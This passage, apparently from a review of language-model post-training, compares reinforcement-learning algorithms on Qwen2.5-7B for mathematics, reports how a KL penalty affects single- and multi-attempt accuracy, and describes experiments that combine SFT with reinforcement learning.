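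The choice of algorithm seems to matter less among those that learn from fresh samples. Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 mathematics problems with PPO, GRPO, DAPO and three related methods. They measured how far each trained model's accuracy on one attempt fell short of the base model's accuracy with 256 attempts. The gap ranged from 42.6 points for the best method to 43.9 for GRPO, the worst. This 1.3-point difference is small compared with the effects of the base model, although a larger model or a longer run might separate the methods more.

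The same experiments also directly tested the KL penalty, which *DAPO* had removed without comparing runs with and without it. Adding the penalty to GRPO with a coefficient of 0.001 left accuracy with one attempt about the same but greatly reduced accuracy with 128 attempts. This is surprising because a penalty for moving away from the base model might be expected to preserve the variety of its answers. The result somewhat supports leaving the penalty out of RLVR for mathematics, but it comes from one model and one coefficient.

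### Running SFT and reinforcement learning together

Nearly every recipe since InstructGPT has put SFT before reinforcement learning, so few comparisons between recipes can test that order. Bansal and colleagues tested it on their small models. SFT on mathematics lowered scores on six benchmarks outside mathematics by 4 to 8 points on average, while reinforcement learning left them almost unchanged.

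They also tried running SFT and reinforcement learning together. At each step, they calculated one update from a batch of demonstrations and another from the policy's own answers, then applied the average. With one demonstration per problem, this gave higher accuracy over 32 attempts than SFT, reinforcement learning or the usual sequence of the two, and it kept the base model's general skills. But accuracy on a single attempt, which is what most users of an assistant see, was lower than with either method alone.
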